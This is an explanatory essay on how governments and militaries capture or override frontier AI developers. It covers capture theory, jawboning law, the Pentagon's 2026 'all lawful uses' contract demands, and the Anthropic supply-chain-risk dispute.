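# How governments and militaries capture or override AI developers and their oversight bodies

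## What it means to capture or override an AI developer

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. They sell to governments, answer to them and sometimes have them as shareholders, but they do not always do what governments want. A developer may refuse to let an army use its model for some purpose, or may want to publish a model that officials think dangerous. A state overrides the developer if it sets aside that one decision, and captures it if it gains a lasting hold over how the company makes decisions, so that it does not refuse again. States can also override or capture the bodies that check developers, such as a company's board or a public regulator.

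Calling an act "capture" or "override" does not settle who is right. A minister who insists on the last word over a weapon or a dangerous product has a serious case, because voters choose their government but not the directors of an AI company. The developer also has a serious case when it knows more than the official about how its model fails, or when the use it refuses would harm the citizens the official serves. Such disputes will probably become more common. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. In the most extreme form of involvement they describe, a national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.

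### The decisions a state can take over

People often call all of this nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the term is only partly helpful, because seizing a company is just the most extreme form of state control on a long continuum. Control depends on who holds "custody, release authority, access controls, and ultimate decision rights", and a state can get most of that without buying any shares. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives an example from US law. If the president used emergency powers over scarce supplies to reserve the available computing power for a government project, nobody else could train a frontier model, which would be much like nationalisation.

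The first question is who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because the holder can run the model and alter it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a state that holds the weights no longer depends on the vendor's policies, finances or staff security clearances.

A developer that keeps the weights also decides what it trains the model to refuse. It may train a model to decline requests for help with a biological weapon, for example, and customers who use the model through the developer's servers will get that refusal regardless of their contract. Developers also set out who may use the model, and for what, in a usage policy. Governments have an interest in these rules too, especially when the users are foreign. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a national strategic asset whose home state may cut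 off access for countries that have no frontier developer of their own.

The last two decisions on the list are when and how widely to release a model, whether to everyone, to a few trusted customers, or not at all, and who runs the company. A state that picks the chief executive does not need to contest each of the other decisions separately.

### Who checks a developer

An oversight body is any person or institution charged with checking a developer. The company's own safety staff are closest to the work. They test models and can object to a release, but their managers can usually go ahead anyway. The board of directors has more power because it can normally dismiss the chief executive and set limits in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends such limits for one especially risky activity, using AI to speed up AI research. The board would approve red lines on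 how much authority the systems get.

Outside evaluators test AI models and can report dangers, but somebody else has to act on their reports. The US government's own evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Regulators can issue binding orders where a legislature has given them the power. Legislatures write the laws and control public money, and courts can strike down official actions that lack lawful authority. The Cairo Review adds that the few cloud companies whose computers developers use to train and run their models may turn into "quasi-regulators", because they see misuse early and can alert officials.

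Several of these checks are themselves part of the state. A regulator may answer to the minister who wants the developer to give way. Checking the government's dealings with the developer is therefore a separate job from checking the developer, and the legislature and the courts matter most for that job.

### Where the idea of capture comes from

In the study of regulation, "capture" has nearly always meant companies capturing the state, rather than the reverse. Most accounts begin with the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry's benefit. Only the state has the power to coerce, and an industry that can borrow this power can use it to hold back rivals. In one of Stigler's examples, from the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds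 if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". An essay in ProMarket, an outlet on economics and regulation, criticizes his phrase "as a rule" as far too strong. A half-sentence that gets less attention is useful for thinking about AI developers. Stigler wrote that a study of regulation has to explain both when an industry manages to harness the state and when the state picks out an industry "to be used for alien purposes". He treated burdens on industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions and did not dwell on them.

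Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, defined capture more strictly. In their definition, it occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate actions explain a good part of the move. Carpenter and Moss set this high standard deliberately, because they think observers allege capture on very thin evidence. One often-cited example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' view. Olney had a stake in the matter, and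 his prediction doesn't establish that the commission did so.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with the regulation removed or entirely replaced.

Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than industry can be the captor, but the public-interest test becomes very hard to apply when the captor is an elected government. They acknowledge that some people consider the repeated decisions of elected representatives the most legitimate measure of the public interest. By that measure, a government can hardly push a company away from the public interest, because whatever the government repeatedly chooses counts as the public interest. The other measure they mention is a welfare-economics calculation. This would require putting a monetary value on, for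 example, a developer's ban on domestic surveillance and comparing it with the value of the intelligence forgone, and the two sides would never agree on the figures. Carpenter and Moss also cite James Madison, who held that a faction may be a majority of the citizens and still act against the community's lasting interests. I think most readers would agree with him, but his point doesn't settle who decides when a majority is doing so.

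In a solo article for ProMarket, Carpenter proposed a narrower standard: the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld when challenged. This standard helps when the captor is an elected government because it separates enacted law from the wishes of individual officials. An official who pressures a company to do what the legislature declined to require has departed from the standard, no matter how many votes the official's party won. The standard helps less where the statutes are old or grant emergency powers so broad that they permit almost any order.

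### Capture and override defined

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that leaves out the public interest and treats capture as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. This definition is easy to apply but much too broad, since one successful letter to an official would count as capture.

A workable definition of capture is lasting control over how an AI developer or overseer makes decisions, gained through its people, money, information or legal position. An override happens when a government or military sets aside a single decision by a developer or overseer despite its objection. Neither definition depends on whether the public gains or loses, which should be argued case by case.

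Capture is harder to prove than an override because an override leaves a refusal on the record, while a captured board may simply agree, and from outside its agreement looks the same as an independent board's. A claim of capture therefore needs the kind of proof that Carpenter and Moss demand, but with the developer's own likely choice as the baseline instead of the public interest. It must show what the company would have decided if left alone, how its decisions changed, and what the state deliberately did that explains the change.

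Ordinary regulation sets a general rule in advance and leaves each company to make its own decisions within it. A requirement that every developer report serious accidents is one example. An order against one named model is an override, even if it is lawful, because it takes a specific decision away from the developer.

In ordinary purchasing, either side can refuse a deal, and a government that dislikes a developer's terms can buy elsewhere like any other customer. The relationship becomes capture or override when the government uses powers that no other customer has, or when the developer depends so heavily on the government's business that it clears its decisions with the government first.

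When a government only persuades a developer, the developer still makes the decision. Persuasion is hard to distinguish from jawboning, in which officials pressure a private party without issuing a formal order. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) gives the example of President John F. Kennedy, whose critics said he had threatened US steel companies in the early 1960s with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold them to an agreement not to raise prices. Officials jawbone when they lack the power to compel, and also when they have it but would rather not use it.

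Much of this is lawful, and some of it is beneficial. Lakier cites internet law scholar Daphne Keller's argument that it would be perverse if politicians lost the right to advocate the policies they campaigned on by winning office. The Knight Institute's *Jawboning and the First Amendment* also accepts some of it as a legitimate part of governance.

US courts have limited how officials may pressure companies, but the limit is not sharp. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission sent a book distributor notices "phrased virtually as orders". The commission could not punish anyone itself, but it could refer matters for prosecution, and the Supreme Court found that the distributor's compliance was "not voluntary", according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may not threaten companies with regulatory sanctions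 to make them break ties with an advocacy group. Lakier reads that decision as categorically barring officials from using threats or promises to get around constitutional limits, however mild the threat and whether or not it works. Some lower courts had required pressure strong enough to "overwhelm" the company, and Lakier concedes that the Court did not expressly reject their precedents. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the factors that courts use to identify coercion mere "guideposts", SCOTUSblog reports.

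This line of cases protects speech and association, so AI developers cannot rely on it against every government demand. The Cato Institute's *Jawboning against Speech* notes that threats can also compel other kinds of private action. A demand for a copy of the weights, for example, is not obviously about speech.

### Four questions to ask of any case

1. Whose decision did the state displace? If the answer is "nobody's", there was no override.
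2. What would refusal have cost? The loss of one sale is a normal business risk. The loss of a licence on which the whole company depends is close to an order.
3. Did a law authorise the act, and could a court review it? A company can challenge a written order. A hint gives a judge little to work with.
4. How long does the control last, and who can see it? The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, draws the contrast in *The JAWBONE Act*: statutes are public and open to prompt challenge, while jawboning often goes on in private calls and unseen emails.

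Suppose an army licenses a model to translate captured documents and also wants to use it to choose targets, which the developer's usage policy forbids. When the contract ends, the army buys from a competitor. This is neither capture nor override, because the developer still makes all its own decisions and loses only one contract, purchasing law covers the army's choice, and the lapse is public. A government goes further if it formally finds the company a risk to official systems, as the United States did with Anthropic in 2026, because no ordinary customer has that power.

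Suppose a regulator tests an unreleased model, finds that it gives usable instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, and forbids its release for ninety days. The regulator publishes its reasons. The developer objects that the test was unsound, so the order overrides its release decision. If it defies the order, it faces a fine set by statute. It can challenge the test in court, and the order lapses unless the regulator justifies it again. It is hard to imagine the state having a much better case for an override. If the reasons were secret, though, the public could no longer tell a sound order from a pretext, and perhaps the court couldn't either.

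The third case is less clear. A minister telephones the chair of a developer's board, praises the company, wonders aloud whether its chief executive is the right person for the times, and mentions that an export licence is still on his desk. Four months later the chief executive leaves, citing family reasons. If the call caused the departure, the minister replaced the board's judgment with his own on its most important decision. Refusal might have cost the company its foreign sales, although he never said so. No statute let him choose the chief executive, and he issued no order that a court could set aside. The effect could last for years, since the successor may well guess why the job became vacant and defer to the government.

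That would be capture, if it happened as it appears. But the chief executive may have left for family reasons, or the board may already have wanted a change. An investigator would need the licence file, the board's minutes and the successor's next few decisions before saying more. If no licence had been pending and the minister had only given his opinion, the call would have been persuasion.

### The levers

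- Contracts: the government buys only on its own terms, such as "all lawful uses", which lets it use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the usage policy says.
- Blacklisting: a formal finding, such as a US supply-chain-risk designation, allows agencies to exclude a supplier.
- Legal orders: the state compels a company to supply, build, disclose or keep silent. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, for instance, lets the president put government orders first and require information from industry.
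- Control of releases: officials test, delay or block a model, or impose an export control, which requires a licence before technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals.
- Ownership: the state takes shares, sometimes a golden share, a small holding with special rights such as a veto or a board seat.
- Appointments and removals: the state chooses or ousts directors, executives or the heads of oversight bodies.
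- Jawboning: officials press for any of these results without a formal order.

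## Military contracts and the demand for all lawful uses

A developer's usage policy binds customers only because they accept it as a condition of the sale. Most customers accept it without negotiating, but a defence ministry can insist on a contract whose terms take priority over the policy. If the developer signs, the policy still applies to other customers but does not bind the ministry.

A defense ministry's demand that a developer permit all lawful uses is ordinary bargaining as long as the developer can afford to lose the contract. Refusing gets harder when the ministry wants the same term in every AI contract it signs and recruits rivals who accept it. The ministry can also ask for a model that declines fewer requests, so that the model's refusals no longer back up the developer's usage policy. The US Defense Department tried all of this in 2026.

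### How developers loosened their own rules

The developers had begun to relax their rules before the Pentagon demanded it. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a narrower ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. Even under the old ban, the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to OpenAI employees whom TechRadar cites. Microsoft had a licence to offer the models there under different policies.

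In 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and all four agreements provide for data to flow both ways between the company and the military. The prototypes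 later became the basis of the tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

None of this proves capture, because competition for government money would explain it, and so would a sincere change of mind about what democracies need from their technology companies. But by the end of 2025, the contracts had given four frontier developers a working relationship with the military that they could lose.

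### The instruction of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026 that the Defense Department, which the administration now also calls the Department of War (DoW), must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language into any DoW contract" for AI services within 180 days. That period ended on 8 July 2026, and the Department doesn't appear to have published a standard clause.

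The rest of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute.

In a 12 January speech quoted by LexBlog, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful systems "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department". According to Defense One (2026), the new term means that AI need only meet the legal standard the Department applies to force in general, rather than a higher one. How much the term permits therefore depends on what the law prohibits, and the law leaves a lot open in the two areas that worried Anthropic most, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

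### What the law leaves open

No US statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth, and neither does US policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The main restraint is an internal Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, whose current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

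The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the human "judgment" required here is broader than manual control. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. The weapon can then operate autonomously, without a human approving each strike, although many people assume that approval is required.

The Pentagon wrote this rule and can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires a review every year after that. One stated aim, quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced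 human judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it. There is a reasonable case for regular review, since a rule from January 2023 predates most of the systems it now governs, but a developer that has agreed to all lawful uses has no say in the result.

Warren writes that the Department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, officials have generally needed a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar information, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not believe it needed a warrant to buy it. When analysts had to search such data by hand, they could follow only a limited number of people. A language model can combine movements, purchases and contacts for a great many people at once, and every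 step may be legal. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave surveillance through commercial data as an example of the loopholes in current law.

Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that Hegseth insisted Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Under that standard, the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a doubtful use is lawful and, for secret work, often the only ones. A court can rule only if someone with a right to sue learns what happened. A developer that reads the law differently can refuse the request, but it may then be in breach of contract.

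### The terms that developers accepted

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). OpenAI announced a classified agreement the next day. OpenAI has published extracts from its contract, so its deal is the easiest to examine.

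According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), the military may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI presents this as a red line, but the condition narrows the ban considerably. If the Department's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment rather than human control, the ban may apply to very few weapons.

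OpenAI also says later changes in law or policy can't loosen the deal, because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its 2023 date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date. An unpublished part of the contract may resolve this.

The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. After a public backlash, the two sides agreed on stronger wording, but they had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change on 3 March. The addition bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance and expressly covers personal data bought from commercial sources, which on paper deals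 with Amodei's example. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the caveat about intent was a "get out of jail free card", since an agency could collect Americans' data while aiming at something else.

OpenAI also says the Department promised to keep the system away from its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. The contract language OpenAI published does not include that promise, and Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe it was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

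The public knows Google's terms only second-hand. TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) relays a report by The Information, which Reuters could not verify. The deal reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's surveillance clause, and the words about oversight could be read as permitting these uses when such oversight exists.

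xAI agreed in February to put its Grok models on classified systems. It has not published its terms, although The Information describes them as similar in kind. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: SpaceX, which now includes xAI, along with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a startup named Reflection. Some of them had active contracts, while others had agreed in principle and expected a formal contract later, a Pentagon official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

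These deals probably have different terms despite the shared phrase. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's agreement requires uses to be consistent with civil liberties and constitutional rights. Another source told Newsmax that one company, which the source did not name, had secured human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said guardrails were negotiable with all the companies.

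If so, the failure of negotiations with Anthropic is odd. Tech Policy Press asks why the administration accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it had treated as a power grab. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI granted the general permission first and then tied most of its limits to existing law, whereas Anthropic wanted its limits to hold regardless of what the law allowed. Warren asked Hegseth whether any of the eight had received terms that he had not offered Anthropic.

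### Contractual and technical limits

A contractual limit works only if somebody notices a breach and is willing to act on it. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms, but after what happened to Anthropic, a company would hesitate to do so. A technical limit applies when a user makes the request, so it doesn't depend on anyone being willing to act afterward.

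Training is the deepest technical limit, since a model trained to refuse a request will usually refuse it even if the contract permits it. The Pentagon tried to loosen this limit too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not include it.

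It is unclear whether this version of the contract was the one signed. The Intercept had asked the government only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI's account may well be correct, but even on that account the Pentagon proposed the words. It had an understandable reason to, since a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb-disposal team. But a single refusal rate counts that kind of failure together with refusals the developer intended.

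Where the model runs also matters. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud and runs its own "safety stack" around them, including classifiers, smaller programs that flag forbidden requests. It says it will not supply models with the "guardrails off", and that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a copy on the weapon itself. But a model in a distant data centre could choose the targets and pass them to a drone that needs no language model on board. CSIS, a Washington think tank, discusses treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in itself. By that definition, a cloud model could be part of an autonomous weapon.

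A safety stack also offers less protection if the government can require the developer to change it or can change the model itself. Google's reported contract requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Nvidia makes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The military can retrain such a model on its own machines to stop refusing requests, possibly without the developer knowing.

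OpenAI's last safeguard is its engineers with security clearances, and it promises to keep safety researchers among them. They may see misuse that no classifier catches. But the government grants the clearances and can withdraw them, and an engineer who sees something alarming in a classified programme can't simply tell the press. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the whole OpenAI arrangement as "80% safety theater", though he was a competitor who had just lost the business, and his figure is rhetoric. OpenAI's control over hosting and filters does limit military use for as long as the company keeps it.

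### How much leverage the money gave

In February 2026 Anthropic reported revenue at a yearly rate of about $14 billion. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1.4% of that. OpenAI's equivalent contract spread the same sum over two years, and on that schedule Anthropic stood to lose about 0.7% of its revenue a year. A fast-growing company could easily absorb that loss, so the contract alone gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic's policy.

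Rival developers gave the Pentagon more leverage over Anthropic. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals of 1 May would push Anthropic to give up its objections. Michael told CNBC that relying on one company would have been irresponsible, and that the Pentagon found other suppliers once it learned that its partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's general AI portal offered models from three developers by 31 August. Buyers normally gain leverage by finding other suppliers, but the government could put more pressure on a company by shutting it out of other business.

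### A civilian clause of the same kind

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a similar term in early 2026. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contractors would have granted the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have barred AI systems from refusing to answer or analyse because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. Vendors would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the clause would apparently have allowed refusals learned in training, though it might have ruled out filters that enforced company policy.

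The draft would have applied to companies with no influence over frontier developers. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier met every requirement, although it uses the supplier's model under standard terms it cannot negotiate.

GSA revised its clause in June 2026 after industry objected. The revision limits the licence to the purposes and scope of the particular contract, and contractors need not disclose their model weights, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. Comments closed on 3 August. GSA, a civilian agency, published its draft and invited criticism, whereas the Pentagon negotiated privately with one company at a time. That difference may help explain why only GSA softened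 its terms.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The charge rests on the democratic argument that elected officials should have the final say. There is also a practical concern, because commanders who plan an operation around an AI system need to know it will work. If each supplier sets its own limits and can revise them, soldiers may discover in the middle of an operation that their model won't perform a task they need.

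The developers' best reply is that declining to supply a product is not a veto, because the military can still do the same lawful thing with another company's model, or with none. In 2026 it found several willing suppliers. The worry about reliability is sound, but the parties could address it by fixing the limits in advance and barring the developer from changing them during the contract. The Pentagon had accepted such limits from Anthropic before it decided to remove them. The developers' reply is weaker if every frontier developer refuses the same thing, because then the military has no substitute. That is plausible, since OpenAI describes its red lines as "generally shared by several other frontier labs".

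Developers defend their limits by pointing to what the law doesn't cover, as well as to their knowledge of how models fail. The law was written when no machine could read everything the government owns. It does leave a gap over commercial data, and there is no statute on autonomous weapons.

The government can answer that Congress should fill gaps in the law. A company that fills them through its contracts makes policy for a whole country and can reverse it just as privately. OpenAI and Google did so in 2024 and 2025, when they loosened rules that outsiders relied on. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits questions like surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

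Her objection applies to the Pentagon's term as much as to the developers' limits, since both settle public questions in private documents. Congress has started to address these questions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports progress in committee, but the rules are still some way from becoming law. Legislators would also need to know what the military has already agreed to, and on 6 July Warren was still asking Hegseth for the text of all eight agreements.

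## Exclusion from government work: the Anthropic supply-chain case

Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract, but the US government had stronger powers under laws that Congress wrote to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive computer systems. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued designations against Anthropic under two of these laws at once. The company challenged both. By the end of September it had won one case and lost the other, so it could not do defence work but could still sell to the rest of the government.

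### Two red lines and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what followed. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than its commercial customers had. By January 2026, the military's version permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic called its red lines.

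In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI portal. The Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the red lines. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about them by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and they traded draft contract wording.

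Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. His objection to surveillance was partly technical too, as he warned that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address. The reliability objection would disappear as models improve, whereas the legal one is an opinion on what Congress should have done. An elected government has more reason to resent a supplier for expressing that opinion. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company if it preferred one.

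Michael thought Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other part in military decisions. If Michael's account is accurate, the offer was bad, because commanders don't want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation.

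Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth never suggested that the model was unsafe or open to tampering. Hegseth then said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

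### From a social media post to a formal finding

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

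Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for the government, the Treasury dropped them within a week, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

Michael gave the official reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, the next working day. He wrote that a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become "an unacceptable national security threat". He argued that Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law's, asked for an approval role in operations, and grown hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. The last complaint rested on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a Pentagon software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to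 that use.

Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording with the message "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. The order also barred contractors from using those products in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review, which publishes commentary by law firms. Anthropic pointed out in court filings that the Pentagon wanted up to six more months of service from a company it had just declared a security risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

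### Two statutes and two courts

Both statutes let the defence secretary exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. They define the danger differently.

| | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252) | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
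| To what | national security systems | covered information-technology products |
| Which court heard Anthropic | federal district court, San Francisco | federal appeals court, Washington |

Congress wrote the language of Section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2018, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which has broader wording.

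Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. The petition in Washington challenged only the FASCSA designation. The lawsuit in San Francisco, which went to Lin, challenged the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's post.

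### The interim rulings of March and April

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked all three measures before her until she could decide the case. The order restored the situation before the announcements, but she said expressly that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to another supplier. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

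Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the petition. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April in the court's *Order* (2026). They compared the harm to each side without deciding who was right about the law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The United States was fighting Iran at the time. The comparison omits the designation's effect on other suppliers that might now hesitate to refuse the government anything. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly.

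MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the two orders left Anthropic barred from Defense Department contracts but able to work with other agencies. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the April order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

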